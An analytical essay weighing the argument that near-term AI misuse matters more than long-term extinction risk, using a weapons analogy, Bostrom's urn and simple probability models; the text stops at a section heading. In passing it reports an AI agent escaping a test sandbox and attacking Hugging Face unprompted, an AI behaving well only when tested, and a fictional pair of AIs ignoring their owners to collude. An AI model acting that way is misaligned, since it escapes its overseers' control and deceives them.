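# Near-term misuse of AI and speculative long-term risk: the primitive-weapons analogy and the competition for attention

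## The argument, who has made it, and the terms it uses

Some people worry that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do harm, or could after the next release, by helping fraudsters, aiding surveillance, spreading disinformation or taking jobs. Others worry that much more capable systems might escape human control and, in the worst case, end human life. For more than a decade, critics of the extinction worry have answered that present harms deserve the attention. Many add that talk of extinction takes attention away from those harms.

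The argument is an analogy between AI and weapons. People hurt one another every day with clubs, knives and guns, while the weapon that could destroy everything is still imaginary, so anyone who wants less violence should focus on the people and weapons that already exist. The reply is that the same people would do more harm with stronger weapons. On this view, the knife and the doomsday device are two stages of one problem, and anyone who takes the knife seriously already has a reason to think about the device.

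The comparison is a type of argument that seems to have no single source. Its parts appear separately in articles and interviews from 2015 to the autumn of 2026, which use other images (a crowded Mars, a hammer, an idiot with nuclear codes).

### Two claims in one comparison

People who use the comparison usually claim both that near-term misuse matters more than long-term risk (the priority claim) and that attention to long-term AI risk reduces attention to present harms (the distraction claim). A 2023 essay in Noema made the distraction claim, arguing that a focus on rogue superintelligence (AI that outthinks humans in every area) could draw the attention of regulators, the public and researchers away from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI.

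A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who thinks knife crime matters far more than a doomsday weapon may also think that a dozen physicists studying the weapon divert no resources from the police. It is also consistent to think the weapon matters more and grant that it draws press coverage away from knife crime. The priority claim depends on how bad each harm is, how likely it is and how much anyone can do about it. The distraction claim is about how newspapers, funders and legislatures behave, so only evidence about their behaviour can settle it. In economic terms, the distraction claim is that the two concerns are substitutes, so that more attention to one means less for the other. They might instead be complements, with attention to one raising attention to the other.

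Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, group this family of arguments under the heading "Something Else Takes Priority" and reply that the scarcity these arguments assume is only apparent. Their reply is also an assertion, since they offer no measurement of attention to support it. They classify sceptics by type of mistaken thinking, so they start from the view that the sceptics are wrong.

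### The weapon is far away

Andrew Ng, who helped found the Google Brain research group and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument in an interview. Siegel (2015) reposted it in *The case against killer robots* on the site Robohub on 27 February 2015. The full text, on Splinter, is more careful than the one line still quoted from it. Ng granted that a colonised Mars might one day be overcrowded and polluted, with people dying, and that somebody would then have to deal with it, but he saw nothing productive to do about it now. He thought evil AI was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years off and could see no path to it from the software he was writing. A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported the short form: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

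Ng's argument has two premises, that the danger is distant and that there is nothing yet to work on, and neither implies the other. Work today on an asteroid a century away might well be worthwhile, and nobody may be able to do anything about a danger due next year. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply to the second premise, which points out that nobody is spending serious money on moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies already put a lot of money and talent into more capable AI. On this reply, the fairer comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people will breathe, drink or eat there. The reply does not address Ng's estimate of centuries, and refuting that would take evidence about the pace of progress.

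Ng had added the distraction claim to his argument by 2017, when he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was whitewashing a more serious problem, the displacement of workers.

Ng still rejects extinction warnings in 2026, but on other grounds. In September he called them "much more science fiction than science" and argued that they could distract from practical safety work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He accepted that AI brings real risks, including cybersecurity. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that at a summit in New Delhi he described the warnings as a business tactic that wins publicity, impresses investors and invites regulation against free rival models. By then software agents running on OpenAI's models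 had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. In response, Ng said he saw engineering problems of the kind that aircraft makers solve by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. In neither appearance did he argue that the danger is centuries away, so anyone who repeats the Mars line today relies on a premise that he did not use there.

### The harm is already here

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a different case in the *Washington Post* in 2021. He pointed, in MIT News's summary, to the effects of existing AI on the labour market, criminal justice and democratic politics, and asked for oversight. He told readers to stop worrying about evil superintelligence and to be afraid of AI, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now".

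The blogger Scott Alexander criticized Acemoglu's article in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He found only one argument in it, that AI cannot be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. By the same reasoning, he wrote, today's hurricanes would refute forecasts of famine from climate change in 2100. One of his readers, Eugene Norman, objected to the comparison in the blog's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Norman argued that future climate change is a continuation of the present process, whereas nobody has shown that today's narrow AI systems lead to superintelligence.

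Alexander is right that present harm is no evidence against future harm. But "stop worrying" can also be advice about what to worry about instead. On that reading, the article depends on the distraction claim, and Acemoglu gave no evidence for it if Alexander's account of the article is fair. Norman's objection matters more for the weapons comparison, because the reply about stronger weapons assumes the continuity that Norman denies.

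Some of the near-term harms Acemoglu warns about, the clubs and knives of the analogy, were also speculative in 2021. Alexander points out that a study Acemoglu co-wrote found that firms exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no discernible link between AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) conceded that no conclusive evidence showed the costs he described to be imminent or substantial. He wanted to understand them before they became hard to reverse, which is a good reason and the same one people give for studying superintelligence.

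Acemoglu has changed his mind about what AI can do, but he still fears mass joblessness and what it would do to liberal democracy. In 2021 he wrote that AI had nothing close to true reasoning. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, that you would need to have "your head in the sand" to still call it a stochastic parrot (a machine that strings together plausible words without understanding), and he praised its work on mathematical proofs.

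The argument from present harm reached its widest audience in 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied the next day that the war in Ukraine and the ongoing pandemic were already urgent. It added that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It closed by dismissing "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

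In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) replied to the editorial that it is absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. They also accused the editors of ignoring the consequences of being wrong, since the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. They suggested commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species. They took no position on whether the risk is real, but argued that the editors could not know enough to dismiss it. Their reply is a strong answer to the charge of "fearmongering", but a much weaker one to an editor who accepts the risk and thinks that space for coverage is limited.

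### The danger is the person holding it

Other critics emphasize the people who use AI, which brings their arguments closest to the analogy with clubs and knives. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated the priority claim in the headline of a December 2024 WIRED article, which Kapoor's list of his *Public Writing* gives as "Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence". They developed their position in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. At the Delhi summit, Ng compared AI to a hammer. He said that no one blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it, and that a business should not get away with pleading "my rogue AI did it".

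Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is a clear recent example. Franzen, a technology journalist, fears people who train and deploy AI to hurt others much more than he fears AI acting for itself. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. He adds that if one did attack, people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. His argument depends mostly on the first reason, which is only a belief, and plenty of intelligent humans have placed no value on the lives of others. Franzen also sees great value in political and industry cooperation on AI safety, so he accepts the priority claim but not much of the distraction claim.

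Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), starts from similar premises but reaches a different conclusion. In spring 2023, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he set aside superintelligence as an immediate worry and focused on "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but used everywhere and connected to everything. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power often depends on access: "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". It is useful to distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from access, meaning how many people can obtain and use it, at what cost and with how much skill, because an increase in either can increase harm.

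The line about the nuclear codes also comes close to answering the weapons comparison, because the only thing that changes about an ordinary person in it is what he holds. Marcus refused to rank the concerns. He noted that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on it. He wanted people to think much harder about criminals and terrorists using language models, and to treat those models as practice for technology that may be harder to control.

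### Misuse, mistake and misalignment

These writers use "risk" for several different things, and three words help to keep them apart.

*Misuse* is harm that someone causes by using a technology for a harmful purpose. In a report that Marcus quotes, the European police agency Europol described criminals using language models to write phishing messages faster and more convincingly than before. Phishing messages trick people into handing over money or passwords.

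*Mistake* means harm that nobody intended, caused by careless or ignorant use or by an error in building or setting up the system. An example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because its software failed to recognise them.

*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. A recent example is the attack on Hugging Face. DT Next's *Loss of control* reports that during an OpenAI cybersecurity test in what should have been a sealed environment, the AI got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, though no human had instructed it to attack another company.

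One event can involve both a mistake and misalignment, as when the AI escaped through weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had not spotted. The words people choose to describe such an event affect who gets the blame. Ng's talk of engineering problems stresses the mistake. Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit concerned with superintelligence, called the episode "GPT's first felony", which stresses the misalignment.

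The weapons comparison fits misuse well and mistakes tolerably (guns go off by accident). It has no obvious place for misalignment, because a weapon has no aims of its own. The Astral Codex Ten essay's main distinction is between people misusing technology, which is an old problem, and "technology misusing itself", which is a new one. The comparison also leaves out job loss, the harm that Ng in 2017 and Acemoglu throughout put first. A firm that lawfully replaces its clerks with software harms them without misuse, mistake or misalignment.

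### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

The usual labels for the two sides, "near-term" and "long-term", are ambiguous. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers use them to mean four different things, sometimes switching between meanings within a single definition. They separate impacts (when the harm comes), capabilities (how advanced the system is), certainty (how well anyone understands the harm) and extremity (how large the harm is), each of which is a matter of degree.

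In the weapons comparison, all four distinctions line up. The club is here now, crude, certain and limited in its damage, while the doomsday device is distant, advanced, speculative and total in its damage. Real cases line up less neatly, as a rough placing of five of them shows.

| Case | When the harm comes | System | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing written with a chatbot | Now | Today's | High | Limited per victim |
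| Lasting change in privacy norms from data-hungry software | Over decades | Today's | Low | Possibly large |
| A bad actor building weapons of mass destruction with a language model's help | Possibly soon | Today's or slightly better | Low | Very large |
| The attack on Hugging Face | 2026 | Today's | It happened | Limited |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | Disputed | Far beyond today's | Low | Total |

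The privacy case comes from Prunkl and Whittlestone, who worry that researchers neglect the long-run effects of present systems because neither camp sees them as its concern. Price and Connelly raise the weapons case as a near-term threat that people notice only if they follow the newest AI. It is unclear how to apply a rule of "near-term first" to either case.

The labels also obscure what people disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it would come soon. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and how feasible it is to work on the problem today. Some of the disagreement is also moral, since a person who puts the worst-off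 first may choose to work on AI and social justice however likely superintelligence is.

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" are least confusing when they refer only to capability. Near-term concern is then about harms from AI systems that exist or are about to exist, and long-term concern is about harms from systems much more capable than today's, whenever they arrive, which may be soon. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Whether or not the estimate is right, it expresses a long-term concern in this sense, even though it covers only the next ten years.

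## What the weapons comparison proves and where it fails

The comparison between AI and weapons is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that such an argument starts from accepted similarities between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further way. The similarities usually support the conclusion to some degree without making it certain. Here the accepted similarity is that people use both clubs and AI to hurt one another. The conclusion is that, just as it makes sense to deal with clubs before doomsday devices, it makes sense to deal with the misuse of today's AI before superintelligence.

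How well the comparison supports that conclusion depends on why it makes sense to deal with clubs first. There are three possible arguments, and each fails in a different way: clubs may do more harm in total, their harm may be better known, or the problem may lie with people rather than weapons.

### Many small harms against one large harm

The most natural way to spell out the comparison is as a sum.

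1. Crude weapons hurt a great many people every year.
2. A doomsday weapon would hurt vastly more people at once, but it will probably never exist.
3. So crude weapons do more expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability).
4. People should work first on whatever does the most expected harm.

The third step needs numbers, because "probably never" may not be low enough. Say that a frequent harm kills *n* people a year, and that a catastrophe that would kill *N* people has a probability *p* each year. The catastrophe's expected toll is *p* × *N* deaths a year, so the frequent harm is worse in expectation only if *p* is smaller than *n*/*N*. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of today's AI killed 10,000 people a year. With about 8 billion people alive, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 800,000 for misuse to be the worse harm in expectation.

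A critic might be able to defend a figure that low, but would have to argue for it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is roughly 1 per cent a year, about 8,000 times the threshold. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, it would still exceed the threshold. Counting the people who would never be born lowers the threshold further.

The fourth step has a gap too, though this one helps the critic. What matters for deciding where to work is how much harm the work would prevent. If money spent on fraud reliably prevents fraud, and money spent on superintelligence prevents nothing, fraud should come first even if superintelligence does more expected harm. That was half of Ng's argument about Mars. So this reading goes through if the catastrophe is extremely unlikely or if nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and the weapons comparison is no evidence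 for either. (Whether real weapons have killed more people in many small incidents or in a few huge ones is a question for casualty records.)

### Known harms against conjectured ones

Critics can avoid the arithmetic by appealing to the quality of the evidence.

1. Plenty of evidence shows that crude weapons hurt people.
2. Only conjecture supports the danger from the doomsday weapon.
3. A harm that people have evidence for takes priority over a harm they only conjecture, however large the second might be.

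People do argue like this. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of speakers on both sides of the AI debate, records five who held that other catastrophic threats outweigh AI takeover. They considered climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI-enabled conflict near-certain or at least more credible, and takeover speculative, distant or physically constrained. Engineered pathogens are an odd inclusion among the "known" threats, because there is no agreed example of a catastrophe caused by one. "Known" here seems to mean that people can picture how such a catastrophe would happen.

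Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. They argue that nobody has comparable past cases or known rules for AI catastrophe, so forecasts of it are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

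*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. The group points out that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, a risk that supposedly has a solid basis. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 per cent and a quarter were above 40 per cent, and two sets of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. No one has a precise model of how AI erodes social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that harm seriously.

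The group's main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described "base-raters", who doubted the worst forecasts because the world rarely changes that fast, and "growthers", who extrapolated the curve. Waiting for proof turned out to be a terrible policy. The example supports the AI case less than the group suggests, since pandemics had happened before and this virus was already spreading in Wuhan, whereas no superintelligence has ever existed. But it counts against the third premise as a general rule, because a government that followed that rule strictly would have ignored the virus until it had evidence of harm at home.

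Most critics would presumably accept a softer rule, that conjectured harms deserve less weight. This rule is reasonable, but applying it means returning to the calculation above with a smaller *p*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues along these lines that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weaker than their supporters think, then poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. This is a legitimate way to reach the priority claim, but it requires examining the arguments about superintelligence and finding their faults, which is the work the weapons comparison was meant to avoid.

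### Dangerous now and dangerous later

Scott Alexander objected to Acemoglu's argument on the grounds that danger now does not imply safety later. This objection applies to any version of the comparison that treats today's harm as a reason to doubt future harm. Besides the example of hurricanes and the famine of 2100, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a fall of half a per cent in the Dow yesterday is no reason to stop worrying about an economic collapse. A hurricane today is also plausibly an early sign of a worse climate later. If AI is like that, present harm should make people more worried about the future.

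Eugene Norman objected to this extra suggestion, arguing that narrow AI (AI built for a single task) need not lead to superintelligence. He also said that algorithms will never become self-aware. In a follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander replied that they don't need to be. Programs without self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go, and a submarine can launch a nuclear missile whether or not it can truly "swim".

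Alexander also answered that some programs called "narrow" are more general than others. A formula that decides who gets parole will never be good at anything else, but the program that learned Go by playing against itself also learned chess, and became the world's best chess player within a day, because its makers had built it to learn board games in general. Alexander expected learning programs to keep getting more general, from board games to video games to writing to whole professions. He admitted that his case for human-level AI within fifty years would not satisfy a jury.

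Five years later, Norman's premise looks weaker than his conclusion. Even Acemoglu has changed his mind about what AI can do, and the leading systems no longer seem built for one task. They may still stop short of superintelligence, and a comparison with the weather can't rule that out.

Another reader, Dionysus, offered a better defence of putting present dangers first, using the example of a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400. The engineer sees gunpowder weapons improving, predicts that they will one day destroy whole cities, and calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. He is right about the trend, but the committee is useless because nobody has discovered uranium or knows what an isotope is. A more sensible engineer tells him to think about Ottoman cannon, which might soon be able to break the city's walls. A third reader, Deiseach, compared superintelligence to a tower like the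 Burj in Dubai. Stone Age people could not have built one by piling up more rocks, because it depends on steel, and almost nothing they learned from rocks would have helped.

Alexander replied that the story works only if superintelligence corresponds to the nuclear bomb. If today's AI harms are like fireworks keeping people awake, and superintelligence is like the Ottoman cannon, the same story favours the people who worry about superintelligence. This objection seems right, and it is a serious problem for the weapons comparison in general, because the person telling the story chooses which weapon stands for which danger, and that choice determines the answer.

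AI researchers also have a sample of what they fear, which the committee of 1400 did not. By 2021, as Alexander noted, researchers had already seen an AI learn to recognise when it was being tested, behave well during the test, and return to its faults outside it. This is a toy version of the problem they expect from far stronger systems, and they can experiment on it while it is harmless, although that doesn't show that the research will succeed.

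### People as the source of danger

The remaining version of the comparison is familiar from arguments about gun control.

1. A weapon does nothing until a person uses it, mishandles it or builds it badly.
2. So every harm done with a weapon has a person among its causes.
3. So anyone who wants less harm should work on people and leave the weapons alone.

The last step does not follow. It requires the amount of harm to depend mostly on the person and hardly at all on the weapon, but the same man can kill far more people with a machine gun than with a knife. Alexander similarly argued that any general-purpose technology lets evildoers do evil more efficiently, as electricity did with electrified fences and the electric chair.

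Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt a more serious version from remarks that critics had made in the press. They call it the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailties are the ordinary limits of human beings and their organisations, such as ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, and they can affect how people design an AI system, how they use it and how they regulate it. In slightly simplified words, the argument runs:

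1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties will reduce the existential risk.
3. Therefore, reducing those frailties will reduce the existential risk.
4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway, quite apart from existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover.

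The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

Swoboda and his co-authors object mainly to premise 5. A good reason to do one thing does not remove the reason to do another, so the defender has to show why people should not do both. They add that somebody may have to study the doomsday scenarios to find out which frailties matter. A defender who replies that doing both would take too many resources needs evidence for that claim.

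They also doubt premise 1. Researchers in separate laboratories might each act sensibly, yet others could combine their results into something dangerous. AI systems might also do part of the research themselves. The defender can answer that failing to coordinate, or delegating carelessly to an AI, is a human frailty. But then every technological disaster counts as frailty if one traces the decisions back far enough, and "reduce frailty" just means "prevent disasters". To say anything useful, the defender has to name particular failings and remedies, and choosing them may require studying takeover after all.

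Two further objections concern the room for error. If superintelligence is an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly, which is not true of most technologies. People may also be unable to overcome their frailties well enough. Swoboda and his colleagues argue for more drastic precautions because Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent AI researchers, disagree so completely about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong. That disagreement is also a reason to distrust the more alarming forecasts, so I give this objection less weight than the one about premise 5.

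A better defence of the argument than the paper's would drop "only" and argue about proportions. If human carelessness, greed or malice plays a part in most of the ways AI could go badly wrong, then measures against those failings reduce most of the risk, and they are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives examples from biology, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking who has access to dangerous materials. These help whether or not an attacker used AI. They might even stop an AI that was acting for itself, since it would also need to obtain materials.

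On a limited budget, that is a reasonable argument for spending most of the money on frailty. But it falls well short of showing that there is "little need" to spend on anything else, and someone still has to estimate what share of the risk the frailties account for.

### The rogue human

The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan replied to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They noted that "risk from AI" suggests an AI acting on its own, and asked about people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do is far more likely to come much earlier from a "rogue human" with an AI's help.

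An AI that attacks by itself has to form the aim, make the plan, get money and equipment, and avoid getting caught, while an AI that helps a person can leave most of that to the person. Misuse therefore requires only less capable systems, which arrive earlier. This is a persuasive case for working on misuse early, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert who had signed the extinction statement, came to share part of this view. In Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he said he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and agreed that more urgent risks deserve more weight.

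The argument is weaker for the worst harms. Plenty of people want money or revenge, but very few want everyone dead, themselves included, so here it has to rely more on negligence than on malice. The time between AI helping people do harm and AI doing harm on its own may also be short. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to, while most people were still arguing about what criminals would do with chatbots. The attack did limited damage, so it hardly refutes a claim about catastrophes, but it makes it harder to assume that misuse will come "much earlier" than harm AI causes on its own.

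More importantly, the argument implies that the danger of misuse grows with AI capability. The rogue human is as dangerous as a rogue AI only because he has a very capable AI to help him. He would be much less dangerous with a 2015 spam filter. So nobody can use this argument and also hold that the danger lies in the person and the power of the tool hardly matters. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes an argument that uses the same premise to support the other side. In that argument, AI is an existential risk because it will speed up the development of other technologies that could threaten humanity and let many more people get hold of them. The paper also lists two counterarguments: people may develop a catastrophic technology without ever using it, and such technologies may not be feasible soon.

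Lazar, Howard and Narayanan could accept this concession. They wanted extreme future risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it, and asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work on present AI. They also argued that the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from those who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that AI company leaders are in the best position to do so. The rogue they had in mind is therefore closer to an arms manufacturer than to the man with a club.

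In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor tie misuse more closely to capability. They are known for arguing that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms take years to reorganise their work around a new tool. They say explicitly that this reassurance does not extend to misuse, because an attacker can skip that reorganisation. In their view, the level of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

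### Where AI differs from a club

Unlike a club, which only adds force to a blow, AI can supply skill, and many would-be attackers have been harmless because they lacked it. Swoboda and his colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers easily repurposed an AI system made for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would put terrible abuses within reach of individuals, because knowledge alone would be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical know-how that nobody gets from reading. Controlled trials can measure how much AI helps an unskilled person. If it helps a lot, this difference from the club supports the view that stronger tools make people more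 dangerous, and it also makes near-term misuse a bigger problem than the analogy suggests.

Another difference is that AI is easier to copy. Somebody has to make each club, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced AI and what the public can use at a few months at most, partly because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Waiting until the doomsday weapon exists may therefore leave only months to prepare, which strengthens the case for acting early on long-term concerns. But easy copying also makes it much harder to control who has the technology, which supports the critics' view of what to do. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should put their effort into making hospitals, power grids and other likely targets harder to damage.

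A club cannot decide to hit anyone. If an AI can act without its user, "people, not tools" is false of it. This difference matters most to those who fear superintelligence, and it is also the most disputed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that writers on existential risk discuss AI as a potentially autonomous agent, and that whether AI could escape human control remains highly contested.

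The same difference limits what the standard reply to the weapons comparison can show. If the knife and the doomsday device are two stages of one problem, that is a reason to fear what people will do with stronger AI, but not a reason to fear AI that pursues aims of its own. Such misalignment is a separate problem and needs its own evidence.

Finally, AI is useful for defence in a way that clubs are not. Programs that search software for security holes have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders adopted these tools too, and had deeper access than attackers to the systems they were testing. They acknowledge that the change was painful, since for a while fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline, and they expect schools and hospitals to be at real risk this time. Still, AI's usefulness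 for defence supports the view that society can absorb AI misuse as it absorbed earlier kinds.

The weapons comparison is much less useful when the risk is misalignment. The AI Futures Project objects that there is no defence if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned. In its scenario, an American and a Chinese system ignore their owners and strike a deal with each other. The scenario is fiction, not evidence, but a defender who relies on AI does have to be able to trust it, which was never a concern with shields.

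## Models of how misuse and mistakes grow with power and access

If stronger tools make people more dangerous, it matters how fast the danger grows as the tools improve and spread. A few simple models of this growth help show which quantities matter most, though they contain no data on AI catastrophes because there have been none.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey (harmful, or mixed blessings). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

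Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

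People in this story are just as malicious as they were in the real 1930s, and only the difficulty of making the weapon has changed. The story is therefore a good counterexample to the view that danger lies almost entirely in people rather than in their tools.

1. In any large population, a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million.
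2. As long as mass destruction is difficult, hardly any of them can cause it.
3. A new technology might make it easy enough for many of them.
4. States cannot watch everyone closely enough to stop them all, and the threat of punishment does not deter them.
5. So such a technology would probably devastate civilisation.

A technology can be this dangerous without being a doomsday device. It might be extremely easy to use and moderately destructive, so that the damage comes from hundreds of separate attacks. Or it might be only moderately easy to use but so destructive that one successful attack is enough. Bostrom thinks a group such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used a weapon of the second kind.

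Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

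New technology could cause catastrophe in ways other than giving individuals easy access to weapons. A new weapon might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. Millions of people might each do slight damage for ordinary gain, as they do when they burn fossil fuels, until the total becomes ruinous. An invention might also carry a risk that nobody notices until it is too late.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

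A short formula shows how the danger from individuals depends on access. Suppose *N* people have access to a technology, and each has a yearly chance *q* of trying to cause a catastrophe with it and succeeding. The chance that a given person does not cause one is 1 − *q*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is

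1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The table uses a *q* of one in a million, a round number chosen for illustration. The last column shows the result if half of the dangerous people lose interest, which lowers *q* to one in two million.

| People with access | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one | Chance if *q* is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
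| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

With a hundred times as many users, a risk of about one in ten becomes a near certainty, even though no individual has become more dangerous. Greater capability has the same effect. Each user's *q* is the chance of trying multiplied by the chance of succeeding, and when *q* is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on *q* × *N*. An AI system that made each attacker ten times as likely to succeed would therefore raise the risk about as much as one that reached ten times as many people.

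In the last column, halving the number of willing attackers roughly halves the risk when 100,000 people have access, but makes almost no difference when 10 million do. So the advice to work on people and leave the tools alone is good for technologies that few people can use, and gets worse as more people gain access.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, ten or thousands. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, and the number of attackers required is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on upwards. Halving the residual then helps only if the number required is between 4,000 and 8,000, so it removes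 about 8 per cent of the risk.

### Attackers who are not independent

The formula assumes that people act independently, but attackers copy one another, and Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would give many others the idea. If copycats add to the original attackers, the chance of a first attack stays the same and the number of attacks rises. If the total number stays the same but attacks come in clusters, fewer years have attacks, but those years have more of them. With 100,000 people and attacks that always come five at a time, the yearly chance of any attack falls from 9.5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

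Attackers may also depend on the same tool. Suppose 10 million people could use one AI system to plan an attack, but nobody knows whether its plans work. The plans are equally likely to be useless, making *q* zero for everyone, or to work well enough to make *q* two in a million for everyone. The average *q* is still one in a million, but the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 50 per cent instead of 99.995 per cent. The near certainty in the table follows only if *q* is known. Someone who doubts that the attack is possible at all should expect a much lower risk, however many people have access.

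### People who differ in skill and intent

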